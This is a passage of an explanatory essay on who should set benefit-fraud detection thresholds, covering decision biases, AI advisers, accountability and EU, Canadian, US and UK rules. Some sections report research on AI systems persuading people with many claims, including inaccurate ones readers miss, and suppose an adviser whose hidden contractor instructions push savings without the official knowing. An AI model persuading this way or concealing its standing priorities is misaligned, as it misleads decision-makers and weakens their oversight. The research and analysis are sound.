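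People also tend to favor an option when it is described as present practice. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to members of the public. The politicians were more inclined than the public to keep a policy when the researchers described it as the status quo. In the invented table, the label "present practice" gives D this advantage. An analyst can test for it by asking the official whether she would move to D if the agency were already running B. If she would keep whichever system was in place, she may be attached to the status quo, or she may be weighing the cost and risk of changing systems, a legitimate concern that deserves its own row.

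### How people set weights

People tend to spread weights too evenly over whatever list they are given. As a result, splitting one objective into several parts usually increases its total weight, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in experiments published in 1988. The invented table has one row for wrong claims found and three for the burden on eligible people: needless checks, long waits, and the difference between disabled people and others. If someone weighted the four rows equally, finding wrong claims would get only a quarter of the weight, although the two goals have equal standing. If the analyst split wrong claims found into fraud, claimant error and official error, that goal's share would rise to half.

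Grouping the rows under the two goals, and asking about the goals before the rows within each, would reduce this problem. But it makes another problem worse, because research on range sensitivity has shown that people asked about goals in general tend to ignore how far the options differ on each. The analyst therefore still has to show them the actual quantities.

The unit in which people value options can also change how they rank them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports paid online experiments with 151 people on lotteries and 152 on delayed payments. In direct choices, people favoured the safer lottery and the earlier payment. When they stated what each option was worth in money today, they gave higher values to the riskier lottery and the later payment. The reversal disappeared when people instead valued lotteries in probabilities and delayed payments in waiting time,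 which made each option easier to compare with its stated value.

This supports using even swaps, in which the official values needless checks in terms of wrong claims found rather than in money. If an analyst asked her to price a needless check in pounds, her figure might contradict her own choice between B and D. However, the experiments used small gambles and payments, and the people who set the values would receive the money themselves.

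### Does experience protect officials?

Experience offers only a little protection. The politicians whom Sheffer and colleagues tested were at least as prone as the public to several common errors. They were more likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and their willingness to take risks depended on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, found the same sensitivity to this framing among staff of the World Bank and the British government's aid department. Letting the staff discuss a problem with each other reduced some of their errors.

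Toma and Bell's results are a little more encouraging. Their officials responded more to impact than the public did, with an elasticity of 0.33 against 0.21, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The most sensitive quarter of officials valued programmes almost in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to programmes whose impact differed by a factor of 1,000.

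Knowing the subject seemed to help officials more than seniority did. Those who judged programmes in their own field were more sensitive to impact, but neither pay grade nor self-reported experience with evaluations was clearly linked to sensitivity on its own. A combined index of experience strongly predicted sensitivity, though the researchers had not specified it in advance. An experienced benefits manager may therefore read a table of fraud checks better than a newly appointed minister, but would probably still gain from a good layout, since the aids helped officials as well as the public.

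### Taboo trade-offs

A table that shows a trade-off clearly can damage the reputation of the person who signs it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies what happens when someone openly trades a protected value, one that people think nobody should exchange for money or convenience. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend money on an operation to save a young boy or on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him when he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him when he saved the boy after long thought than when he saved him at once, as if even considering the price were wrong.

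Other participants read about an administrator who could save only one of two boys. They admired long deliberation, because both sides of the choice were protected values. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, and he calls exchanging a life for money a taboo trade-off.

An official risks seeming to break a taboo if she signs a note accepting five needless checks for each wrong claim found. She may attract less criticism with a phrase that omits this ratio, such as the Department for Work and Pensions' statement that its Advances Model minimises the impact on legitimate claimants. Tetlock's experiment suggests a motive for such vagueness, but it measured observers' reactions and does not establish that any particular agency is vague for this reason.

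The strength of the taboo must also depend on how heavy the burden is. Few people would be outraged that an agency had accepted a one-day delay for some applicants to prevent fraud, and airport passengers put up with searches for similar reasons. Stopping a family's Child Benefit for weeks is closer to the hospital case.

The official could present the choice as a tragic one by pointing out that wrong payments use up money meant for people in need. Tetlock's later work suggests that people object less when both sides of a trade-off are protected values. But this description is honest only if the money saved goes to other claimants. If it returns to the Treasury for general use, she is still trading the time and income of eligible people for public money, and she should say so.

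## Can an AI adviser set out a trade-off without deciding it?

An AI system can do much of the analyst's work, such as finding the options, drafting the consequence table and writing the covering note. This work involves value judgements, and even if the system leaves the final choice to the accountable decision-maker, some of those judgements will narrow her options before she sees them. The people who build and instruct the system can make the judgements visible and leave the most important ones to her.

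### Judgements the official may never see

The first judgement is what to measure. Suppose a check costs £50 in staff time and finding a wrong claim saves £400. If the agency asks for the threshold that saves the most money, the software picks option A, which saves £340,000 after costs, against £330,000 for option B. It accepts up to seven needless checks for each additional wrong claim found. If it also counted a cost of £5 to each eligible person checked, option B would come out ahead. The software treated that cost as zero because the agency had no figure for it, without anyone deciding that it should be zero.

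The search method can also leave out options. A program that tries thousands of sets of weights and lists the best option for each will find A, B and C but never D, because no weights select D. If D is the agency's current practice, the list will omit it.

The system then has to order and describe the options. D looks like a loss of 700 detected wrong claims if A comes first, but a gain of 200 if C does. Moving from D to B adds 800 needless checks among 98,000 eligible people, which a summary could call "a modest increase" or "an 80% rise". Both descriptions are accurate, but they give different impressions of how much the burden matters.

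A recommendation is easier to notice, unless the system has to make one to carry out its instructions. An official might tell it to "cut overpayments while protecting eligible claimants" and to propose a threshold, without specifying how much of one goal to give up for the other. The system then has to choose an exchange rate between them. It might give the goals equal weight, which can lead to A, B or C depending on the scales used to measure them. If it reports only the threshold, the official cannot tell which rate it used.

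### Can software recognise a hard choice?

One safeguard would be a system that could detect when its instructions do not settle a choice. Wang argues that AI agents built to balance several objectives cannot do this. He calls a choice hard when its options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Engineers build such agents in two main ways, and he finds the same gap in both. Some agents combine the objectives into a single total. For any two options, one total is higher or the two are equal, so the software cannot represent a third possibility. Other agents compute the frontier and stop there. This keeps A, B, C and D on the list, but it does not distinguish the hard choice between A and B from easy ones. For example, the frontier would also include an option that found 1,601 wrong claims and checked 9,400 eligible people. Hardly anyone would hesitate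 between that option and A, which finds only one fewer wrong claim and checks 4,400 eligible people.

Looking for signs of hesitation inside the software doesn't help either, because an agent that gives two options a 50% probability each may lack information, or the options may be equally good.

Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. If an agent needs a precise exchange rate between values, designers cannot align it with values that have none. An agent that learns from people's choices will mistake arbitrary picks for preferences. And people have reason to distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as they would distrust such a person.

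As a remedy, Wang proposes giving the agent several sets of weights, each a reasonable way of balancing the objectives, and letting it choose only when the same option scores highest under all of them. An agent given exchange rates of 5 and 8, those of the two officials who disagreed over A and B, would report a hard choice. Wang has not tested this idea, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single set of weights.

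An agent that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. People sometimes do this by reconsidering what they care about, but Wang knows of no AI system that can revise its own objectives in a comparable way. The agent could hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or be given the freedom to change its objectives. Wang does not decide whether agents should have that freedom, which might produce an agent whose goals conflict with ours. Handing the choice to a person is impractical for a self-driving car but easy for a fraud threshold, which an agency might review once a year.

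The best objection to the remedy is that it moves the value judgement to whoever chooses the sets of weights. If the sets run from 3.5 to 6, they all select B and the agent proceeds without telling anyone. If they run from 5 to 8, it stops. The person who sets the range therefore decides whether the official is consulted. The limitation also seems to come less from optimisation than from giving the optimiser a single exchange rate, since an ordinary spreadsheet could run the same test if someone entered a range of rates. Wang acknowledges that people have long relied on conventional software that cannot recognise hard choices, but replies that AI agents have more general tasks and less supervision.

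His argument concerns agents that make decisions, and he doubts that it applies directly to language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A language model can easily write that a choice is hard, but in his view it is imitating a decision-maker rather than weighing the options. An agency could test whether such a warning is informative by giving the model pairs of options from the frontier, some easy to choose between and some hard. If the model calls every choice difficult, the official learns nothing from the warning.

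### Arbitrary advice between balanced options

*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) studied what people do when software recommends an option without good grounds. In two experiments, 90 people, most of them engineering students, chose between pairs of brackets for a jet engine. The first group of 33 balanced low weight against stiffness, and the other 57 also considered manufacturing time. Each person made 30 choices and saw which bracket an AI model had supposedly recommended.

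The researchers simulated the model by sorting 381 real designs into layers. They took the frontier as the first layer, removed it, took the frontier of the remaining designs as the next layer, and repeated this until no designs were left. A design in an earlier layer counted as better. When two designs came from the same layer, the suggestion was arbitrary. Options A to D would all fall in the same layer, so any suggestion among them would be arbitrary too.

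With two objectives, the typical participant followed the arbitrary suggestions 78% of the time, compared with the 50% the researchers expected. People followed them most when the two designs differed greatly on both objectives, as A and B do. With three objectives, the figure was about 45%, which chance could explain. Half of the second group saw an example meant to explain each suggestion, but the examples made no detectable difference.

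When one design was better by the researchers' ranking, people relied on the model too little. Its suggestions were right 71% of the time, but the typical participant followed only 57% of them in the first experiment and 62% in the second. Some participants gave priority to strength because the part was for an aircraft, while the ranking weighted the objectives equally, so their "errors" were partly disagreements about values.

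The 78% figure needs some caution because nobody chose without advice, so participants might have preferred some of the suggested designs anyway. The two experiments took place two years apart with different pairs of brackets, so the third objective may not explain the difference in results. Participants were also told that the model would suggest the best answer, though it might not always be right, which gave them reason to think a best answer existed even when the ranking produced none. An adviser that presented the two designs as tied on its ranking might have had less influence, but the researchers did not test this.

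### Conflicting values in language models

A language model's training can affect how it balances two goals that its instructions leave unranked. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflicted. They sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all since superseded, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The scores differed widely between models on more than 70,000 of the requests.

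One request came from someone with a board presentation in 30 minutes, who wanted a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would halve IT costs. An official in a hurry might ask for a similar paragraph about option A, and the answer could depend on which model her agency had bought. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in answers from Anthropic's models than in the others, and there was more emphasis on efficiency in answers from OpenAI's. If similar differences affect advice on fraud checks, changing supplier could shift the balance between the goals without any official deciding to do so. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They used an Anthropic model to identify the values in the answers, and three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

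They also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Three AI models acted as judges, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five tested. The judges found fault with all five answers for 9.7% of the requests on which the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. One request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges ruled that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. The researchers suggest that a truly neutral position may not exist in such cases. Any two judges agreed on only about 68% to 77% of answers, so it is often unclear whether an answer breaks the rules.

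### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the 2025 version, encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that this version also tells models to present perspectives from across the range of opinion, state their assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. These rules suit an adviser with two unranked goals, which would either state the exchange rate it had assumed between them or ask for one. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

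OpenAI uses a chain of command to resolve conflicting instructions. Its own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. This ranking doesn't settle which goal comes first when one official names both in the same sentence. It could also work against her if a contractor has set up the agency's adviser to put savings first. That instruction may outrank her request for a balanced comparison, and she may never see it. The agency should therefore show her the adviser's standing instructions along with its advice.

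Anthropic relies more on judgement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company now keeps rigid rules only for absolute prohibitions and otherwise wants its Claude models to apply broad principles to new situations. Anthropic sets out these principles in a constitution, which it uses in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that publishing the constitution lets people tell which behaviour the company intended. *Claude's constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

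An agency can't tell from either company's document how a model will describe options A to D. It would have to test the model on its own tables, varying the order of the options and the wording of the instruction to see whether the advice changes.

### Persuasion by an AI system

An AI adviser that favours an option may be very good at arguing for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance.

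The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly the length and speed of a human writer, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones.

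The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, so the results do not show that a system asked for a neutral table will push the reader towards one option. The participants also were not officials reading a briefing. But if a contractor instructed an AI adviser to promote savings, it could try to persuade the official, who might not notice. Checking every figure in the briefing would help, and limiting its length might too. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it does not show whether a shorter briefing alone would be less persuasive.

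The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again, usually about ten months later. That does little to protect an official who approves a threshold the same day she reads the advice.

### Should an AI adviser recommend?

The general arguments for and against recommendations also apply to software, but AI changes how much each one matters. A human analyst can sign an opinion and defend it at a meeting, but nobody is accountable for a language model's opinion in that way. If many agencies use the same model, its recommendations could also lead them to apply one exchange rate to benefits that should have different ones.

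An AI adviser that recommends nothing still chooses which measures and options to present and how to describe them, so it can hide a preference just as a human analyst can. It can also argue for every option quickly. An official could ask it for the strongest case for each option in turn, which few human analysts would have time to write.

The bracket experiments suggest that when one option dominates another, the adviser should say so firmly, because participants rejected about a quarter of the correct suggestions. When no option dominates, an unexplained recommendation may influence the official more than it should, so the adviser should lay out the options and make any recommendation conditional on an exchange rate between the objectives, as a careful human analyst would. An official who wants to know which option the system would recommend can ask after writing down her own provisional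 choice. This order seems sensible, though none of these experiments tested it.

### When should it stop and ask?

An adviser should ask about values when the answer could change the option it puts forward and its instructions don't already provide that answer. Suppose the official has said she would accept between 3.5 and 6 needless checks per wrong claim found. On the central forecasts, B is the better option throughout that range, so asking for a more exact figure would waste her time. If she has said 5 to 8, the better option depends on where in that range her figure falls, so the adviser needs to ask whether she would check 2,600 more eligible people to find 400 more wrong claims.

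The wording should not favour an answer. "Shall I go ahead with B?" makes B the default and mentions neither quantity. The adviser should also ask whether anything is missing from the table before it ranks the options. An official worried about long waits may prefer D, and a count of only wrong claims and needless checks will not show this.

The decision-maker can't resolve uncertainty about facts by thinking harder about her values. The forecasts put the rate for moving from B to A anywhere from 4.5 to 11, which overlaps with both of the ranges she might have given. The adviser should report the overlap and propose a trial.

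A system that also runs the checks cannot stop to consult the official on every claim. It should refer the trade-off to her when the agency sets the threshold, and again if the results move outside what she approved. If she chose B expecting 1,800 needless checks and the system is on course for 2,500, she has not agreed to that trade-off. Until she first decides, the system should keep D in place and show her that it is still in force. D also favours one balance between the goals, but the agency has already adopted it.

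## Who should make the choice, and how is it assigned?

An AI adviser can refer a trade-off to the accountable decision-maker only if the agency has appointed one. Staff may review every claim the software flags even though nobody has decided how many eligible people it should flag.

### Three decisions behind every check

Running a fraud check involves three decisions:

- which goals count, such as finding wrong claims, sparing eligible people, and checking disabled people no more often than others
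- where to set the threshold, which in the invented example determines whether staff check 300 eligible people or 4,400
- what to do about one claimant, once a member of staff has looked at the evidence

Parliament and ministers usually set the goals, which may stay unchanged in law for decades. An agency can reset its threshold every year, and its staff may decide thousands of claims in a week.

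People can easily answer a question about one of these decisions by describing another. If a campaigner asks why a system flags so many eligible people, the agency may reply that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That explains how the agency treats people after they are flagged, but not why the system flags so many who are eligible.

It's also possible that nobody in the agency chose the threshold, because staff kept the supplier's default. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that the people who build such systems have to choose cut-offs and decide which errors are acceptable. A bank's credit-scoring system, for instance, might screen out risky borrowers but also turn away some safe ones. An agency that buys fraud-detection software may likewise be adopting the supplier's judgement about which errors to accept.

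### What a case officer can change

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) distinguishes two decision-makers. The strategic decision-maker chooses the software and the social goals it should serve. The practical decision-maker sees the software's recommendation about a particular person and decides what to do. The main example is an employment service where software predicts each jobseeker's job prospects and recommends an action, such as paying for a course, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

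Caseworkers in a benefits agency cannot make up for a badly chosen threshold. Under option A, staff receive 6,000 flagged claims. They can decide in favour of all 4,400 eligible claimants, but by then those people have been through a check, and 2,900 of them have waited more than two weeks for their money. Staff also can't correct the wrong claims that the software missed, because they never see them. There are 400 of these under option A and 1,300 under option C.

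Staff can, however, change the balance between the goals without meaning to. Option B involves 3,000 checks and option D involves 1,900. If the two options differ only in their threshold, a busy office that clears the 1,100 lowest-scoring flagged claims unchecked has turned B into D, which the decision-maker rejected. It has done so by treating only 1.1% of all claims differently.

Tschiatschek and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. They trained a model on 506 records of housing in Boston to predict whether prices in an area were above the median. They penalised it when its predictions varied with the proportion of Black residents or with the property tax rate, and gave each penalty a weight. A wide range of other weights would have led to the same predictions in at least 99% of cases. They conclude that an overseer who changes one decision in a hundred can obscure the strategic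 decision-maker's priorities. But the weights may simply not have mattered much in this small data set. The simulation also had no human overseers, so it shows only what overseers could do.

Some overrides improve the system, for example when a caseworker knows that a claimant has been in hospital and the software has no record of it. To distinguish these overrides from a hidden change of threshold, the agency can check a random sample of the claims that staff cleared. Of the 1,100 claims that B flags and D does not, 300, or 27%, are wrong. If about 27% of the sample are also wrong, staff have only moved the threshold. A figure of 5% would suggest that they were using information the software lacked.

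Good decisions in each office can also add up to a poor result nationally. Suppose one office serves mainly disabled people and checks 5% of its eligible claimants, while another serves mainly people who aren't disabled and checks 1%. Each office treats disabled and other claimants alike, but across the country disabled people are checked far more often. Tschiatschek and colleagues tried to measure this by splitting their housing data in two, but most of the differences they found could be due to chance. The reasoning still holds, and they suggest showing caseworkers running figures for the whole system.

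They also advise the strategic decision-maker to plan for how caseworkers will use their discretion, for instance by choosing the software that gives the best result if they use it in the worst way allowed. That is very cautious. An agency could instead make sure its forecasts for each option describe the results after staff have acted, and investigate when overrides become frequent.

### What it means to answer for a threshold

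*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, and they may come from someone other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information.

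By this definition, publishing details of a system does not make anyone accountable for it, although it helps a forum to ask questions. Britain's public register of the algorithms that government bodies use held only 125 records by early 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The department in charge admitted to the Public Accounts Committee that some expected records were missing, and a committee cannot question anyone about a threshold in a system it does not know about.

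Even when a forum knows about a system, it may struggle to find the right person to question, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A developer sets a default, an analyst picks the options, a manager decides how many staff to hire, and a minister announces a savings target. All four have influenced the number of needless checks, and any of them can blame the others.

According to Bovens, a forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each member for their own contribution. He considers individual accountability the fairest because blame then matches what each person did, but it works only if the forum can find out who did what. Holding the head responsible is simpler, though she may have to answer for a threshold she never saw. An agency can combine the two approaches by having its head answer to parliament and one of her officials answer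 to her for the threshold.

### What the agency has to give her

If a forum is to question someone about the choice, the agency has to name a person rather than "the department" or a committee whose members can each say they were outvoted. When that person leaves the job, their successor should confirm the choice in writing or change it.

The decision-maker needs authority over both goals. A head of fraud detection with a savings target has good reason to choose A, while a head of claimant service, who hears the complaints, has good reason to choose C. Neither can fairly be held accountable for the balance between the two goals. The agency should give the decision to the most junior person in charge of both, who will probably have more time for it than the agency's head. She also needs some control over staffing, because she can't do much about the long waits under B if she can't hire anyone.

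An official who has to justify a choice must explain why it was better than the alternatives, so she needs to see them before she decides, in a table like the one for options A to D. She also needs enough time to send the table back and ask for another option. If she receives it an hour before the deadline, she is responsible for the decision but has no real choice about it.

The decision-maker should write down her reasons when she decides. Reasons written after a scandal tend to fit whatever happened, and a forum reviewing the decision can't tell whether she held them at the time. The record should also include the exchange rate she accepted between the objectives and any objections from colleagues.

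Finally, she needs protection from changes she did not approve. A supplier may update the model, an analyst may add a data source, or the mix of claimants may shift, and any of these can increase the number of needless checks even if the threshold stays the same. The record should state what staff may change on their own, which results require a fresh decision, and when she will review the choice. A review date matters even if nothing seems wrong, because forecasts can be badly wrong, as the distance forecast for the American lung policy was.

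**A decision record for option B (invented data, per 100,000 claims)**

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Move from option D to option B on 1 March 2027 |
| Decision-maker | Janet Holroyd, director of benefit payments, in charge of fraud detection and claimant service |
| Answers to | The head of the department, who answers to Parliament |
| Forecast | 1,200 wrong claims found (1,100–1,300); 1,800 eligible people checked (1,700–1,900); 600 eligible people waiting more than two weeks |
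| Reason | I would accept up to five needless checks to find one more wrong claim. Moving from D to B takes about 2.7, and at most 4.5 on our forecasts. Moving from B to A takes about 6.5. I accept the longer waits only while we recruit more staff. |
| Objection | The head of claimant service prefers D because nobody waits more than two weeks under it |
| Staff may change | The wording of letters and the order in which they check claims |
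| Needs a fresh decision | Any change to the threshold, the data or the point at which we stop payments; more than 1,900 eligible people checked; fewer than 1,100 wrong claims found; more than 600 long waits; more than 48 in every 1,000 eligible disabled people checked |
| Review | 1 September 2027. If I do not renew the decision by then, we return to D. |

A forum can question specific points in the record. If staff have checked 2,500 eligible people by the review, a committee can ask why nobody brought the decision back to Holroyd. Her limit of five supports B over D across the whole forecast range. It supports B over A less firmly, because the rate for moving to A could be as low as 4.5, so a committee might ask why she did not order a trial of A. Anyone who thinks five is the wrong limit can also challenge it, because the record states it.

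### What the rules require

The main rules on automated decisions in Europe and North America, and Britain's rules on public spending, do not require anyone to record an exchange rate like Holroyd's. Some come closer than others to naming the person who would set it.

**Who answers for what under five sets of rules**

| Rules | One claimant's case | The system as a whole | Who sets the balance between goals |
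|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained people who can override the software | The agency and the supplier, as organisations | Not specified |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, if the claimant contests a fully automated decision | Not covered by this article | Not specified |
| Canada's directive | A person, when the likely impact is high | A senior official, with higher approval for high-impact systems | Implied by the power to approve |
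| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff, with a route to appeal | Whoever accepts the risk | Implied by accepting the risk |
| UK spending rules | Not covered | The head of the department, and a named owner for each major project | Partly implied, mainly on the side of public money |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out these duties as they now stand. An agency using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output in any particular case and stop it. These powers help with individual claimants, but the provisions give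 overseers no say over how many people the system flags on an ordinary day.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the body will do if things go wrong. The body sends the results to a regulator, which can then question them. But the assessment doesn't cover the benefits the agency expects in return or the options it rejected, so an agency could complete one for A without mentioning B.

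Suppliers of high-risk systems must have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but it covers matters such as testing, data and compliance. The EU is more specific about companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Under its code of practice, they allocate four kinds of responsibility for large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They are also expected to give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money and information (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A benefits agency could similarly name an owner for its threshold.

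Fraud screening for benefits probably counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud before a case handler takes over. It classes the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Act's exception for fraud detection applies to credit scoring, not to public benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Commission published its guidelines on classification as a draft in May 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A simple rule written by officials, such as flagging everyone who has been abroad for 12 weeks, may not count as AI,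 even though it can burden just as many people.

The high-risk duties don't apply to systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. It did so partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises against expecting another delay, since the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. An agency whose system is already running by 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. The amended article does not specify whether lowering a threshold is a significant change.

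Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A law can permit such decisions if it includes safeguards, and people can usually ask for a human to intervene. Britain relaxed its version of the article in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if others rely on it heavily. The article may therefore cover a fraud score that staff almost always follow, but it still concerns decisions about individual people. Article 35 is more relevant to the trade-off because it requires organisations to assess whether risky uses of data are necessary and proportionate to their purpose, but it does not name an official to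 do this.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, to complete an impact assessment before a system goes into use. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. At the upper two, a person has to make the final decision on each case, and the system needs approval from the head of the department or from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Whoever approves a system in effect approves its threshold, but could do so without seeing any alternative, because the directive does not require a comparison of thresholds.

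The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover expected benefits and possible harms, and record who accepts the risk. That person resembles an accountable decision-maker, but accepts the risks of one system rather than choosing between several. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, so an agency might argue that a flag leading only to a human check does not qualify. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, such as the one that ran Michigan's MiDAS system.

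Britain's rules on public spending are older and apply to far more than software. The most senior official in a department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money and must be satisfied that spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. If a minister wants something that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer can ask the minister for a written direction, and responsibility then passes openly to the minister. This is the only arrangement in the table that moves a disputed decision to an elected politician and records the transfer.

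In a benefits agency, however, the tests give more weight to overpayments than to needless checks. Auditors treat every overpayment as irregular spending, so the accounting officer has to explain overpayments to Parliament each year. A needless check that follows the law is not irregular, and the time a claimant spends on it does not appear in the accounts. Major government projects also have a senior responsible owner, a named official whom Parliament can question about the project. The owner of a fraud-detection project could be a natural choice to set its threshold, but some exercises, such as HMRC's checks on Child Benefit, have had no such owner.

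### Who has the right to choose?

Bovens describes a chain of delegation in which voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each is accountable to whoever delegated power to them. Since no calculation can settle the exchange rate between the objectives, a democracy has good reason to give the choice to elected politicians, whom voters can remove.

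But politicians have little time to spend on thresholds, and a minister may change jobs before the first results arrive. Politicians also have a motive not to state an exchange rate between the objectives, because doing so can look like making a taboo trade-off. The Public Accounts Committee did not state one when it told DWP how to use its new bank-account powers, so officials were left to set it.

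A senior official can study the table, order a trial and adjust the threshold when the results come in. She is also more likely to know when a fall in detected fraud came from a staff shortage rather than the threshold. The objection is that expertise in running a benefits system doesn't make her exchange rate better than anybody else's. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe this as a worry about technocracy, or rule by experts, and say it is strongest when a society has chosen its values democratically and an expert then translates them into software. An official's incentives can also distort the choice, particularly if her performance review counts the money she recovered but not the people she inconvenienced.

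Members of the public who live with the system have a different reason to have a say. Claimants bear the burden of needless checks and know things that officials may not, such as whether a two-week delay means missing the rent. In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue for involving such people through deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons, rather than by adding up individual votes. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly labels someone as dangerous. Discussion could help each group understand the other's concern, and might lead to a more acceptable choice even if they never agree.

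Shen and colleagues suggest asking participants to write a policy proposal together and comparing their views before and after the discussion. In a benefits agency, a panel of claimants, taxpayers and caseworkers could receive the table for options A to D and draft the reasons for choosing one. Their short position paper has no results, so it offers no evidence that deliberation would produce a better threshold.

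Someone must also decide who belongs on the panel. Shen and colleagues insist that there are several publics with competing interests, and even claimants disagree. A claimant who has lost income to a needless check may want option C, while another may think that fraud brings every claimant under suspicion. Whoever selects the members can tilt the result, much as an analyst can by selecting the options. A panel also cannot answer for its choice afterwards, which is why Bovens separates participation from accountability. Members of the public give their views before the decision, but no forum can require them to justify it later or make them face consequences.

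Susienka also wants public debate to determine which decisions must stay with people. She argues that in some high-stakes cases a person deserves a human decision-maker even if software would reach the same conclusion. Someone refused a life-saving treatment, for example, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for her. Stopping a family's only income seems a plausible candidate for this right, but approving a payment does not, since most claimants would probably prefer the money today to a person's attention next week. The argument applies better to decisions on individual claims than to the choice of a threshold, because the official who sets a threshold doesn't know whom it will affect.

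Each of the three groups is well placed to make or inform one of the decisions, but none is well placed to make them all. Parliament or a minister can name the goals and set outer limits in terms that voters understand. In the invented example, a rule that the agency may needlessly check no more than 2% of eligible people would allow 1,960 such checks, which rules out A and leaves B, C and D. A named official can then choose among those options and change her mind as results arrive. The new American lung policy came about in roughly this way.

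A panel of people affected by the checks can advise Holroyd before she decides and again at each review. The agency should publish the advice, and if she departs from it, she should have to explain why in the decision record. If the panel preferred D because of the 600 long waits, Holroyd could still choose B. She would have to tell the panel's members why she thought the waits were acceptable, and Parliament could ask her too.

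## Does holding someone to account improve the choice?

Janet Holroyd, the invented official who chose option B, knows that the panel, her head of department and Parliament may ask her to justify that choice. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether expecting such questions improves people's judgement. Sometimes it makes people think more carefully, but at other times they say what their audience wants to hear or defend what they have already done.

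### When people think harder

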